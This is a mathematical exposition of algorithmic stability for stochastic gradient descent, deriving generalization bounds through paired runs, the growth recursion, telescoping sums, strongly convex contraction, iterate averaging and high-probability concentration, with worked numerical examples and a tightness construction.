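# Bounding how far one changed training example moves an iterative learner: recursion, telescoping and Cauchy-Schwarz in stability proofs

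## The quantity to bound and what a bound on it gives

Algorithmic stability is the part of learning theory concerned with how much the outcome of training depends on any single training example. Its main use is to show that a model will do about as well on new data as on its training data. It suits methods that train by many small updates, because a proof can track one example's effect from update to update.

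The standard method of this kind is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). A model has a vector of parameters $w$, and a loss $f(w;z)$ measures its error on an example $z$. Given a dataset $S=(z_1,\dots,z_n)$, SGD starts at some $w_0$ and repeats

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta_t\nabla f(w_t;z_{i_t}),$$

where the index $i_t$ is random and the step size $\eta_t$ sets how far the parameters move. After $T$ steps it stops at $w_T$. Now replace one of the $n$ examples, train again, and ask how far the final parameters have moved. The answer isn't obvious. The new example may come up only a few times, but once it has come up, every later gradient belongs to a slightly different point, and small differences can grow.

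Some vocabulary makes the question exact. Two datasets $S$ and $S'$ of $n$ examples are neighbouring if they differ in exactly one example. Paired runs are two trainings, on $S$ and on $S'$, with the same starting point and the same random choices (the literature calls them "coupled"). Their drift at step $t$ is the Euclidean distance $\delta_t=\|w_t-w'_t\|$, and a hit is a step that uses the example in which $S$ and $S'$ differ. Argument stability is the largest expected final drift, $\sup_{S,S'}\mathbb{E}\,\delta_T$, over all neighbouring pairs. Uniform stability is the same idea measured on the loss. Writing $A(S)$ for the output of training on $S$, it is

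$$\varepsilon=\sup_{S,S',z}\ \mathbb{E}_A\big[f(A(S);z)-f(A(S');z)\big].$$

The expectation covers only the random choices of the algorithm; the datasets and the test example $z$ are the worst possible.

The quantity of interest is the generalization gap, $F(w)-F_S(w)$, where $F(w)=\mathbb{E}_z f(w;z)$ is the expected loss on new data and $F_S(w)=\frac1n\sum_i f(w;z_i)$ is the training loss.

### Why stability bounds the gap

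The proof is a relabelling trick. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, give it as their Theorem 2.2, with the gap defined with the opposite sign. Draw $S$ and, independently, fresh examples $z'_1,\dots,z'_n$ from the same distribution. Let $S^{(i)}$ be $S$ with $z_i$ replaced by $z'_i$. Since $z_i$ and $z'_i$ have the same distribution, exchanging their names changes no expectation, so

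$$\mathbb{E}\,F_S(A(S))=\frac1n\sum_i\mathbb{E}f(A(S);z_i)=\frac1n\sum_i\mathbb{E}f(A(S^{(i)});z'_i).$$

On the other hand $z'_i$ is new to a model trained on $S$, which gives $\mathbb{E}\,F(A(S))=\frac1n\sum_i\mathbb{E}f(A(S);z'_i)$. Subtract:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[F(A(S))-F_S(A(S))\big]=\frac1n\sum_i\mathbb{E}\big[f(A(S);z'_i)-f(A(S^{(i)});z'_i)\big].$$

Each term on the right compares the results of training on two neighbouring datasets at one test example, so each is at most $\varepsilon$ in absolute value. The expected gap is therefore at most $\varepsilon$.

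A toy case shows how loose the last step can be. Let the examples be numbers in $[0,1]$, let the loss be $\frac12(w-z)^2$, and let training return the mean of the data. Replacing one number moves the mean by at most $1/n$, and the loss at any test point in $[0,1]$ also changes by at most $1/n$. The true expected gap is the variance of the data divided by $n$, which is at most $1/(4n)$. The bound therefore has the right rate, but its constant is at least four times too large. Some of that slack comes from taking a supremum where the identity averages over datasets and positions. On-average model stability, a weaker notion, keeps the average.

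### From loss to parameters

Uniform stability concerns losses, while the updates act on parameters. A gradient bound connects the two. If $\|\nabla f(w;z)\|\le G$ everywhere, then $|f(u;z)-f(v;z)|\le G\|u-v\|$, and so

$$\varepsilon\le G\,\sup_{S,S'}\mathbb{E}\,\delta_T.$$

For example, the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-y\langle w,x\rangle})$, with labels $y=\pm1$ and inputs of length at most 1, has $G=1$, so if the expected drift is 0.003, the expected gap is at most 0.003. It remains only to bound the drift.

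A large drift in parameters does not prove a large gap in loss, because two neural networks can have distant parameters and identical predictions, as when one is a copy of the other with its hidden units permuted. The reduction also requires the loss to vary continuously with the parameters. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, note that for a deterministic classifier scored only as right or wrong, uniform stability can only be 0 or 1, and 0 means the algorithm ignores its data. Stability proofs for classifiers therefore use a continuous substitute such as the logistic loss.

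Besides the gradient bound, the proofs rely on three properties of the loss and three elementary facts.

- Smoothness with constant $\beta$ means that $\|\nabla f(u;z)-\nabla f(v;z)\|\le\beta\|u-v\|$. The parabola $w^2/2$ has $\beta=1$; $|w|$ has no finite $\beta$, because its slope jumps from $-1$ to $1$ at zero.
- Convexity means that the graph lies on or above each of its tangents, $f(u)\ge f(v)+\langle\nabla f(v),u-v\rangle$. Both $w^2/2$ and $|w|$ are convex, and $w^4-w^2$, with its two separate minima, is not.
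- Strong convexity with constant $\lambda$ adds $\frac\lambda2\|u-v\|^2$ to the right-hand side of that inequality. Adding $\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2$ to any convex loss produces it, at a price: the gradient now grows without limit, so a finite $G$ exists only on a bounded region.
- The triangle inequality is $\|a+b\|\le\|a\|+\|b\|$. For $a=(3,0)$ and $b=(0,4)$ it reads $5\le7$.
- Cauchy-Schwarz is $|\langle a,b\rangle|\le\|a\|\,\|b\|$. With $b$ a vector of ones it turns a sum into a root of a sum of squares, $\sum_{t\le T}a_t\le\sqrt{T\sum_t a_t^2}$; for $(1,2,2)$ that is $5\le\sqrt{27}\approx5.2$.
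- Telescoping is the identity $\delta_T-\delta_0=\sum_{t<T}(\delta_{t+1}-\delta_t)$, in which all the middle terms cancel. For the values 0, 2, 3, 7 the differences 2, 1 and 4 add up to 7.

### From exact minimizers to iterates

Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced uniform stability in 2002 and applied it to algorithms that return the exact minimizer of a regularized training loss. They defined it by the change in loss when one example is removed. A replacement is a removal followed by an insertion, so it changes the loss by at most twice the bound for a removal. In this report's notation, their result for kernel methods (linear models in a transformed feature space) is that replacing one example changes the loss on any test point by at most $2G^2/(\lambda n)$, where $\lambda$ is the strong convexity that the regularizer supplies and $G$ bounds the gradient of the unregularized loss. With $G=1$,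 $\lambda=0.1$ and $n=10{,}000$, the bound is 0.002.

That argument does not depend on how the minimizer is found. But in practice SGD stops early, and a nonconvex loss may not have a unique minimizer. Hardt and colleagues analyzed the iterates instead, so their bound holds for $w_T$ at any $T$, however poorly $w_T$ fits the data.

A small gap alone is worth little, though. An algorithm that never leaves $w_0$ has perfect stability and learns nothing. What matters is the excess risk, the expected loss on new data above the best achievable. Let $w^*$ minimize $F$ and $w_S$ minimize $F_S$. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, use the standard split:

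$$F(w_T)-F(w^*)=\underbrace{F(w_T)-F_S(w_T)}_{\text{generalization}}+\underbrace{F_S(w_T)-F_S(w_S)}_{\text{optimization}}+\underbrace{F_S(w_S)-F(w^*)}_{\text{approximation}}.$$

The last difference is at most zero in expectation, because $F_S(w_S)\le F_S(w^*)$ and $F_S(w^*)$ has mean $F(w^*)$. So the expected excess risk is at most $\varepsilon$ plus the expected optimization error. Longer training usually shrinks the optimization error but loosens the stability bound.

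For smooth convex losses Hardt and colleagues worked the balance out. Suppose that SGD returns the average of its iterates, uses a constant step $\eta\le2/\beta$, and starts at distance at most $D$ from $w_S$. The stability term is then about $\eta TG^2/n$ and the optimization term at most $D^2/(2\eta T)+\eta G^2/2$. The step size that minimizes the sum gives

$$\frac{DG}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{n+2T}{T}}.$$

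With $D=G=1$ and $n=10{,}000$, that is 0.0173 after one pass and approaches 0.0141 as the number of passes grows. The classical analysis of SGD gives 0.01, but only for a single pass, because it requires a fresh example at every step.

### What a high-probability guarantee needs

The results so far concern averages over possible datasets, but a practitioner has one dataset. Markov's inequality, the usual way to get from a mean to a probability, does not apply because the gap can be negative. For example, a gap of $+0.5$ on half of all datasets and $-0.5$ on the other half averages to zero. A bound on the mean is also not enough when people tune several settings and keep the one with the best training error, because the bound then has to hold for all the runs at once (Feldman and Vondrák, 2019, *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*).

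The additional ingredients are a loss with a finite range, here $[0,1]$, and a concentration inequality. Bousquet and Elisseeff used McDiarmid's: if changing any one of $n$ independent inputs moves a quantity by at most $c$, the quantity exceeds its mean by more than $c\sqrt{n\ln(1/p)/2}$ with probability at most $p$. Replacing one example moves $F(A(S))$ by at most $\varepsilon$ and $F_S(A(S))$ by at most $\varepsilon+1/n$. So, with probability at least $1-p$,

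$$F(A(S))-F_S(A(S))\le\varepsilon+\Big(2\varepsilon+\frac1n\Big)\sqrt{\frac{n\ln(1/p)}{2}}.$$

With $n=10{,}000$ and $p=0.01$, the right-hand side is 0.046 for $\varepsilon=1/n$, which is useful. For $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt n=0.01$ it is about 3.1, which is uninformative because the loss never exceeds 1. Unfortunately, SGD on convex losses reaches its best excess risk when its stability is $1/\sqrt n$.

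The McDiarmid argument is wasteful because the gap is an average of $n$ terms, one for each example, and the argument would give the same bound if they all fluctuated in unison. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, point out that, after a small correction, any two of these terms have covariance at most $4\varepsilon^2$. Their proof uses a telescoping argument that averages out the other examples in nested blocks of doubling size and adds up the differences between about $\log_2 n$ levels, which produces the logarithm in their bound. Feldman and Vondrak (2018) had earlier proved an intermediate result in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*. Up to constants, the bounds compare as follows.

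| Source | Bound on the gap, with probability $1-p$ | Order at $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt n$, fixed $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff | $(\varepsilon\sqrt n+1/\sqrt n)\sqrt{\log(1/p)}$ | constant |
| Feldman and Vondrak, 2018 | $(\sqrt\varepsilon+1/\sqrt n)\sqrt{\log(1/p)}$ | $n^{-1/4}$ |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | $\varepsilon\log n\,\log(n/p)+\sqrt{\log(1/p)/n}$ | $(\log n)^2/\sqrt n$ |
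| Bousquet and colleagues, 2019 | $\varepsilon\log n\,\log(1/p)+\sqrt{\log(1/p)/n}$ | $\log n/\sqrt n$ |

Feldman and Vondrák's 2019 proof, with its constants kept, gives a bound of $32\,\varepsilon\ln(5n^3/p)\log_2 n+2\sqrt{\ln(4/p)/n}$. At $n=10{,}000$, $p=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=1/n$, this is about 1.5, while McDiarmid's inequality gives 0.046. At $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt n$, the 2019 bound falls below 1 only when $n$ is in the billions. The newer theorems settle the rate, but McDiarmid's inequality is still better for $\varepsilon$ near $1/n$. Where a modest confidence level is enough, one can also use the 2018 paper's bound of order $\varepsilon^2+1/n$ on the mean squared gap. Chebyshev's inequality turns this into a bound on the gap that holds with probability at least $1-p$ and grows as $1/\sqrt p$.

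No refinement will remove the $1/\sqrt n$ term, since even an algorithm that ignores its data has sampling error of that order. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2020) proves a matching lower bound of order $\varepsilon+1/\sqrt n$. This lower bound applies to the gap, but not necessarily to the excess risk. *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)* (2021) derives high-probability excess risk bounds of order $\log n/n$ from uniform stability.

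Uniform stability as defined above averages over SGD's random choices, so the conversion controls only the loss averaged over them. To cover the run that actually took place, a proof fixes the random choices and shows that the drift is small for most of them. With reshuffled data the bound gets no worse, because every example comes up exactly once per pass. Under sampling with replacement, an example comes up once on average over $n$ steps, but some come up more often. With high probability none comes up more than order $\log n$ times, so Feldman and Vondrák's bound is worse by only a logarithmic factor.

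Bassily and colleagues state the conversion directly for drift. If the final drift stays below $\Delta$ except with probability $p_0$, and the parameters stay in a ball of radius $R$, then except with probability $p+p_0$ the gap is at most a constant times

$$G\Delta\log n\,\log(n/p)+GR\sqrt{\log(1/p)/n}.$$

The condition on drift is stated for each neighbouring pair of datasets separately. An argument that fixes the random choices needs them to be good for all pairs simultaneously, so anyone checking the proof should look for a step that shows this. The step is easy for SGD because the drift bound depends only on which of the $n$ positions differs, so a union bound over positions multiplies the failure probability $p_0$ by at most $n$.

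### The order of work

A stability proof for an iterative method usually has five stages. First, we pair the runs so that they differ only through the changed example. Second, we bound $\delta_{t+1}$ in terms of $\delta_t$, both at a hit and at an ordinary step. Third, we sum these one-step bounds from the common starting point, where $\delta_0=0$. Fourth, we solve for the drift, since it often appears on both sides of the summed inequality. Fifth, we convert the result into the guarantee we need. We multiply the expected drift by $G$ to bound the expected gap, add the optimization error to bound the excess risk, or use a concentration inequality if the guarantee has to hold for the dataset at hand.

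## Smooth convex losses: pairing two runs and adding up the increments

The basic stability proof for SGD covers convex, $\beta$-smooth losses whose gradients have norm at most $G$. Hardt and colleagues published it in 2016, and it takes about a page. People still start from it. For example, Li and Daescu (2026) restate its recursion in *A Unified Lyapunov-IQC Framework for Uniform Stability* before moving on to accelerated methods.

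### Sharing the randomness

Nothing in the definition of uniform stability connects training on $S$ with training on $S'$. The proof connects them by pairing the runs, so that at step $t$ both use the example in position $i_t$ of their own dataset. If the algorithm also adds random noise $\xi_t$ to each update, both runs receive the same $\xi_t$, which cancels from $w_{t+1}-w'_{t+1}$. (The cancellation fails if the size of the noise depends on the data or on the current parameters.)

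This may look like cheating, because two real trainings would hardly share their random numbers. But expectation is linear:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(A(S);z)-f(A(S');z)\big]=\mathbb{E}f(A(S);z)-\mathbb{E}f(A(S');z).$$

Each term on the right involves only one run, so the two runs may depend on each other in any way, provided each on its own has the distribution the algorithm would give it. For every such pairing, the difference is at most $G\,\mathbb{E}\|w_T-w'_T\|$, and the choice of pairing affects only how tight this bound is. For example, an algorithm that ignores its data and outputs $+1$ or $-1$ by a coin flip is perfectly stable. The expected distance between the runs is 0 if they share a coin, which gives the exact bound of 0, but it is 1 if they use independent coins, which gives a valid but useless bound of $G$.

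The best bound of this type uses the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the smallest expected distance $\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|$ over all pairings of an output $X$ on $S$ with an output $Y$ on $S'$. *Time-independent Generalization Bounds for SGLD in Non-convex Settings* (Farghly and Rebeschini, 2021) bounds uniform stability by $G$ times this distance. The expected drift of paired runs is an upper bound on the distance. A lower bound on stability has to hold for every pairing, so *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (Shin and Park, 2026) uses shared randomness only in its upper bounds.

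Li and Daescu define stability with an absolute value inside the expectation, $\mathbb{E}|f(A(S);z)-f(A(S');z)|$, and with shared random choices. Unlike the version without the absolute value, this quantity depends on how the runs are paired, and it is at least as large. The proof below bounds both versions because it applies $|f(u;z)-f(v;z)|\le G\|u-v\|$ to each pair of runs before averaging.

### When the changed example comes up

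Hardt and colleagues allow SGD either to draw each index uniformly with replacement or to shuffle the data and cycle through them in that order. In practice people also keep a fixed order or use batches, and full-batch gradient descent uses all $n$ examples at every step. For $n=10{,}000$ and $T=50{,}000$, the number of steps that use the changed example is as follows.

| How the algorithm picks examples | Hits in 50,000 steps | Weight of the changed example at a hit |
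|---|---|---|
| One at a time, with replacement | 5 on average | 1 |
| One at a time, random order | exactly 5, one per pass | 1 |
| One at a time, fixed order | exactly 5, at known steps | 1 |
| Random batches of 100, averaged | 500 on average | 1/100 |
| Full batch | all 50,000 | 1/10,000 |

Hits times weight is 5 in every row, and with a constant step size the final bound depends only on this product. The rules do differ in how much the number of hits varies by chance and in when the hits occur. Under sampling with replacement, the changed example never comes up in about 0.7% of runs and comes up more than 11 times in about 0.5%.

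### One step without a hit

At an ordinary step, both runs apply the same map, $U(w)=w-\eta\nabla f(w;z)$, to different points. This map is nonexpansive when the loss is convex and $\beta$-smooth and $\eta\le2/\beta$.

The proof needs an inequality known as co-coercivity:

$$\langle\nabla f(u)-\nabla f(v),u-v\rangle\ \ge\ \frac1\beta\|\nabla f(u)-\nabla f(v)\|^2.$$

Convexity alone gives only that the left side is at least zero. To get the stronger statement, fix $v$ and consider $g(u)=f(u)-\langle\nabla f(v),u\rangle$. This function is convex and $\beta$-smooth, and its gradient vanishes at $v$, so $v$ minimizes it. For a $\beta$-smooth function, a gradient step with step size $1/\beta$ lowers the value by at least $\|\nabla g(u)\|^2/(2\beta)$. The value after the step cannot lie below the minimum, so $g(v)\le g(u)-\|\nabla g(u)\|^2/(2\beta)$. Written out in terms of $f$, this is

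$$f(u)\ge f(v)+\langle\nabla f(v),u-v\rangle+\frac1{2\beta}\|\nabla f(u)-\nabla f(v)\|^2.$$

Now exchange $u$ and $v$ and add the two inequalities. The function values cancel, and co-coercivity remains.

With that in hand, expand the square:

$$\begin{aligned}\|U(u)-U(v)\|^2&=\|u-v\|^2-2\eta\langle\nabla f(u)-\nabla f(v),u-v\rangle+\eta^2\|\nabla f(u)-\nabla f(v)\|^2\\&\le\|u-v\|^2-\eta\Big(\frac2\beta-\eta\Big)\|\nabla f(u)-\nabla f(v)\|^2.\end{aligned}$$

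For $\eta\le2/\beta$ the subtracted term is nonnegative, so the distance does not grow. This threshold is exact, because on the parabola $\beta w^2/2$ a gradient step multiplies every distance by $|1-\eta\beta|$, which is 1 at $\eta=2/\beta$ and 2 at $\eta=3/\beta$. For the logistic loss with inputs of length at most 1, $\beta=1/4$, so any step size up to 8 satisfies the condition.

The auxiliary step of size $1/\beta$ may leave the region where training takes place, so this argument needs convexity and smoothness on the whole space. If the loss has continuous second derivatives, a different argument avoids this requirement. Li and Daescu write $\nabla f(u)-\nabla f(v)=H(u-v)$, where $H$ averages the matrix of second derivatives along the segment from $v$ to $u$. For a convex, $\beta$-smooth loss, the eigenvalues of $H$ lie between 0 and $\beta$, so those of $I-\eta H$ lie between $1-\eta\beta$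 and 1, and the step is nonexpansive on any convex region where the assumptions hold.

Projecting onto a convex set after each update leaves the bound unchanged, because projection does not increase the distance between two points. Let $p$ and $q$ be the projections of $u$ and $v$. By the definition of a projection, $\langle u-p,p-q\rangle\ge0$ and $\langle v-q,p-q\rangle\le0$. Subtracting gives $\|p-q\|^2\le\langle u-v,p-q\rangle$, and Cauchy-Schwarz then gives $\|p-q\|\le\|u-v\|$.

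Dropout and gradient clipping need more care. Hardt and colleagues model dropout as setting random coordinates of the gradient to zero, which shortens the update and so lowers the effective $G$. But dropout also changes the ordinary steps, which can then push the two runs apart. For the loss $\frac12(w_1-w_2)^2$, if two points differ by $(0,1)$ and only the first coordinate is updated, the difference becomes $(\eta,1)$, which is longer. If each coordinate is kept independently with the same probability, the same expansion shows that the expected squared distance still does not grow for $\eta\le2/\beta$. The bound therefore still holds for the expected drift, though not for every individual pair of runs. Gradient clipping raises a similar problem because a clipped gradient is in general no longer the gradient of a convex function.

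### One step with a hit

At a hit the runs apply different maps, $U$ for the example $z$ in $S$ and $U'$ for its replacement $z'$ in $S'$. The triangle inequality offers two bounds on the new distance. One separates the old distance from the two updates:

$$\delta_{t+1}\le\|w_t-w'_t\|+\eta\|\nabla f(w_t;z)\|+\eta\|\nabla f(w'_t;z')\|\le\delta_t+2G\eta.$$

It uses nothing but the gradient bound. The other passes through the intermediate point $U(w'_t)$:

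$$\delta_{t+1}\le\|U(w_t)-U(w'_t)\|+\|U(w'_t)-U'(w'_t)\|\le c\,\delta_t+2G\eta,$$

where $c$ is the largest factor by which $U$ can stretch a distance. Hardt and colleagues combine these bounds in what they call the growth recursion. For any two sequences of updates from a common starting point, with $\sigma_t$ the greatest distance that either update can move a point,

$$\delta_0=0,\qquad\delta_{t+1}\le\begin{cases}c\,\delta_t&\text{at an ordinary step,}\\\min(c,1)\,\delta_t+2\sigma_t&\text{at a hit.}\end{cases}$$

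For gradient steps $\sigma_t=G\eta_t$. In the convex case $c=1$, and for single examples both routes give the same result.

In full-batch descent, every step uses the changed example, so the direct bound would add $2G\eta$ each time, which is too large by a factor of $n$. The proof through the intermediate point compares the two maps at the same parameters, where they differ only in the changed example's term. That term has weight $1/n$, so each step adds only $2G\eta/n$. Chen, Jin and Yu (2018) prove the full-batch bound this way in *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms*. For an averaged batch of size $b$ that contains the changed example, the increment is $2G\eta/b$.

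### Adding up

For convex losses the recursion says that the drift stays put or shrinks at ordinary steps and grows by at most $2G\eta_t$ at hits. Telescoping from $\delta_0=0$ gives

$$\delta_T=\sum_{t<T}(\delta_{t+1}-\delta_t)\ \le\ 2G\sum_{t\,:\,\text{hit}}\eta_t.$$

This inequality holds for every single pair of runs, before any averaging. Under sampling with replacement or a random order, each step is a hit with probability $1/n$, so taking expectations yields

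$$\mathbb{E}\,\delta_T\le\frac{2G}n\sum_{t<T}\eta_t,\qquad\varepsilon\le\frac{2G^2}n\sum_{t<T}\eta_t.$$

The second bound is Theorem 3.8 of Hardt and colleagues. With $n=10{,}000$, $G=1$, $\eta=0.01$ and $T=50{,}000$, it equals 0.1, which is informative for the logistic loss because that loss starts at 0.69 when $w_0=0$. After fifty passes at the same step size, the bound would be 1 and would no longer be informative.

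Hardt and colleagues take expectations at each step rather than at the end. This makes no difference when sampling with replacement. But when the examples are visited in random order, earlier steps affect the chance that the current step picks the changed example, so it is safer to sum the increments first and take the expectation afterwards. That expectation depends only on the probability that each step picks the changed example.

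When the order is fixed and the steps decrease, the bound on the drift depends on the changed example's position. Suppose that SGD makes one pass through 10,000 examples with steps $\eta_t=0.01/\sqrt t$, counted from $t=1$. If the changed example comes first, the bound is $2G\eta_1=0.02$. In a random order the expected drift is at most about 0.0004. Uniform stability is defined by the worst case, so its bound must use 0.02. But the expected generalization gap averages over which example is replaced, as the identity in the previous section shows, and averaging over positions gives the bound $(2G^2/n)\sum\eta_t$ again. So for a fixed order with decreasing steps, on-average model stability gives a tighter bound on the gap.

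When gradients are averaged over a batch, the batch size cancels from the expected bound, because a batch of $b$ distinct examples contains the changed one with probability $b/n$ and, when it does, adds $2G\eta/b$ to the bound. Yin, Pananjady and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Diversity*, do find a limit on the batch size, below which batches are as stable as single examples, because they add the gradients in a batch instead of averaging them. A sum of $b$ losses can be $b\beta$-smooth, so in the worst case nonexpansiveness requires $\eta\le2/(b\beta)$. Their limit allows larger batches when the gradients of different examples point in different directions.

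### Strongly convex losses

If the loss is also $\lambda$-strongly convex, ordinary steps pull the runs together, and the effect of old hits fades. The rate follows from the convex case by a change of variables. Subtract the guaranteed curvature and let $\varphi(w)=f(w)-\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2$, which is convex and $(\beta-\lambda)$-smooth. Then

$$U(w)=(1-\eta\lambda)\Big[w-\frac{\eta}{1-\eta\lambda}\nabla\varphi(w)\Big].$$

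The bracket is a gradient step on $\varphi$ with step size $\eta/(1-\eta\lambda)$. It is nonexpansive when that step size is at most $2/(\beta-\lambda)$, which simplifies to $\eta\le2/(\beta+\lambda)$. Each step then multiplies distances by at most $1-\eta\lambda$.

At a hit the proof has to use the intermediate point, because the direct bound would lose the contraction. This gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\delta_{t+1}\le(1-\eta\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\,\delta_t+\frac{2G\eta}n,$$

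and unrolling it produces a geometric sum:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\delta_T\le\frac{2G\eta}n\sum_{k<T}(1-\eta\lambda)^k=\frac{2G}{\lambda n}\big(1-(1-\eta\lambda)^T\big)\le\frac{2G}{\lambda n}.$$

Multiplying by $G$ gives uniform stability of at most $2G^2/(\lambda n)$ for any number of steps. This is Theorem 3.9 of Hardt and colleagues, who state it for $\eta\le1/\beta$. With $\lambda=0.01$ and the other numbers as before, this limit is 0.02. The step-dependent bound is 0.0126 after one pass and 0.0199 after five, while the convex bound rises from 0.02 to 0.1.

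The original proof by Hardt and colleagues has a gap. The lemma it uses gives only the factor $1-\eta\beta\lambda/(\beta+\lambda)$, which can be as weak as $1-\eta\lambda/2$. With that factor, the geometric sum gives a constant of up to 4 instead of 2, and Chen and colleagues do obtain $4G^2/(\lambda n)$ for full-batch descent. The constant 2 is still correct. *Mitigating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (2025) lists the sharp factor, $\max\{|1-\eta\lambda|,|1-\eta\beta|\}$, which equals $1-\eta\lambda$ for $\eta\le2/(\beta+\lambda)$.

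A strongly convex loss has a finite $G$ only on a bounded region, so Hardt and colleagues project onto a ball. If the strong convexity comes from a regularizer $\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2$ and the loss at $w=0$ is at most 1, the minimizer lies within $\sqrt{2/\lambda}$ of the origin, so a ball of that radius is large enough. For $\lambda=0.01$ the radius is 14.1, and within the ball the regularizer adds at most 0.141 to the gradient norm. This raises $G$ from 1 to 1.141 and the bound from 0.02 to 0.026.

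We can avoid even this small loss in the bound. The intermediate-point bound involves only the difference between two gradients at the same point, $\nabla f(w'_t;z)-\nabla f(w'_t;z')$, and the regularizer cancels in that difference. So $G$ can be the bound for the unregularized loss, and the proof no longer needs the projection. If we also measure the gap in the unregularized loss, the bound is again 0.02. This bound, $2G^2/(\lambda n)$, is the same one that Bousquet and Elisseeff's theorem gives for the exact minimizer, and SGD satisfies it at every step.

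Decreasing steps $\eta_t=1/(\lambda t)$ lead to nearly the same bound through a product that telescopes. A hit at step $t$ adds at most $2G/(\lambda t)$, and the later steps shrink this by

$$\prod_{s=t+1}^{T}\Big(1-\frac1s\Big)=\frac t{t+1}\cdot\frac{t+1}{t+2}\cdots\frac{T-1}T=\frac tT.$$

The remaining contribution is $2G/(\lambda T)$ for every $t$, because earlier hits are larger but shrink over more steps, and the two effects balance exactly. The first $\beta/\lambda$ steps are too large for this argument, but they are unlikely to contain a hit. For a loss with values in $[0,1]$, Hardt and colleagues' bound is $(2G^2+\beta\rho)/(\lambda n)$, where $\rho\le1$ is the largest loss. With $\beta=0.26$, $G=\rho=1$ and $\lambda=0.01$, the bound is 0.0226.

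### Averaging the iterates

Many convergence theorems for SGD concern the average $\bar w=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^Tw_t$ rather than the last iterate. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the two averages is at most the average of the drifts. For convex losses and a constant step size,

$$\mathbb{E}\|\bar w-\bar w'\|\le\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\frac{2G\eta t}n=\frac{G\eta(T+1)}n.$$

This is half the bound for the last iterate, because the earlier iterates had less time to drift. In the running example, it is 0.05 instead of 0.1. Theorem 4.7 of Hardt and colleagues has $T$ where their proof yields $T+1$. If the average is taken over $w_0,\dots,w_{T-1}$ instead, the proof yields $T-1$, so the theorem holds as stated under that reading of "the first $T$ iterates".

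Averaging the iterates helps less under strong convexity, because the drift bound soon levels off. In the example above, the bound after five passes is 0.016 for the average and 0.0199 for the last iterate, and this advantage disappears with more passes.

### A loss that attains the bound

A linear loss makes every inequality in the convex proof an equality. Let $w$ be a single number, let each example $z$ be $G$ or $-G$, and let $f(w;z)=zw$. Let $S'$ be $S$ with one example changed from $G$ to $-G$. At an ordinary step both runs move by the same amount, so the drift doesn't change. At a hit one run moves by $-G\eta$ and the other by $+G\eta$. The drift is therefore exactly $2G\eta$ times the number of hits, and its expectation is $2G\eta T/n$. The expected loss at a suitable test point differs between the runs by exactly $2G^2\eta T/n$.

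Chen and colleagues built the full-batch version. In $S$ all $n$ examples have the loss $Gw$, and in $S'$ one of them has the loss $-Gw$ instead. The average slopes are $G$ and $\frac{n-2}{n}G$, so each step adds exactly $2G\eta/n$ to the distance between the two runs.

The mean outputs on $S$ and $S'$ are $2G\eta T/n$ apart, and the expected distance under any pairing is at least the distance between the means. So no other pairing can improve the sum of step sizes in the bound under the theorem's assumptions.

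The generalization gap here can be exactly half of the stability bound. Suppose that the examples are $+G$ or $-G$ with equal probability and that $w_0=0$. The expected loss on new data is then zero for every $w$. SGD moves against the average $\bar z$ of the training examples, so its expected training loss is $-\eta T\,\mathbb{E}\,\bar z^2=-\eta TG^2/n$. The gap is therefore $\eta TG^2/n$, or 0.05 in the running example.

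A linear loss is an unusual choice for training because it has no minimum and no curvature. Without curvature, the subtracted term in the expansion of the square is zero. When the loss has curvature, that term usually brings the two runs closer together between the steps that use the changed example, but the proof ignores this effect.

The linear loss also shows how much the proof relies on exact arithmetic. Shin and Park study training in which the computer rounds each update to a grid. Take $f(w;z)=-zGw$ with $z$ equal to 0 or 1, $G\eta=0.01$ and a grid spacing of 0.01. If 5,000 of the 10,000 examples are ones, the full-batch update is 0.005, halfway between two grid points. Shin and Park's rule rounds it to zero, so the parameter never moves. With 5,001 ones, the update is 0.005001, which rounds up to 0.01. After 50,000 steps the runs are 500 apart, compared with 0.05 in exact arithmetic.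 Shin and Park prove that the uniform stability of full-batch descent with such rounding can grow in proportion to $T$ however large $n$ is. SGD does better, because an ordinary step on a linear loss still rounds the same way in both runs. For general smooth convex losses, its stability is of order $T/n$ in one dimension but can reach $T^2/n$ in two or more. There are only about $T/n$ hits, too few to account for $T^2/n$ alone, so ordinary steps must also add to the drift.

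### What shared noise hides

Some algorithms deliberately add noise to every update, to protect privacy or to explore. Paired runs share this noise, so it cancels, and the drift bound doesn't depend on how much noise is added. Yet with enormous noise, nobody could tell from the output whether the training data were $S$ or $S'$. The bound doesn't reflect this because it limits the distance between two individual runs, while the quantity of interest depends on the two output distributions.

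A direct comparison of distributions is not hard for full-batch descent with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ in each coordinate. Start both algorithms from the same point. Their next iterates have Gaussian distributions with equal spread, and the centres are at most $2G\eta/n$ apart. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, is then at most $(2G\eta/n)^2/(2s^2)$. By the chain rule for KL divergence these contributions add up over the steps. Pinsker's inequality converts the sum into a bound on the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event:

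$$\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}}\le\frac{G\eta\sqrt T}{ns}.$$

For a test loss with values in $[0,1]$, the expected loss changes by at most this much. In the running example with $s=0.01$, the bound is 0.022, compared with 0.1 from the paired runs. The bound grows with $\sqrt T$ rather than $T$. It also needs neither convexity nor smoothness, because the chain rule always compares the two updates from the same point, so there is no existing distance between the runs for an update to enlarge.

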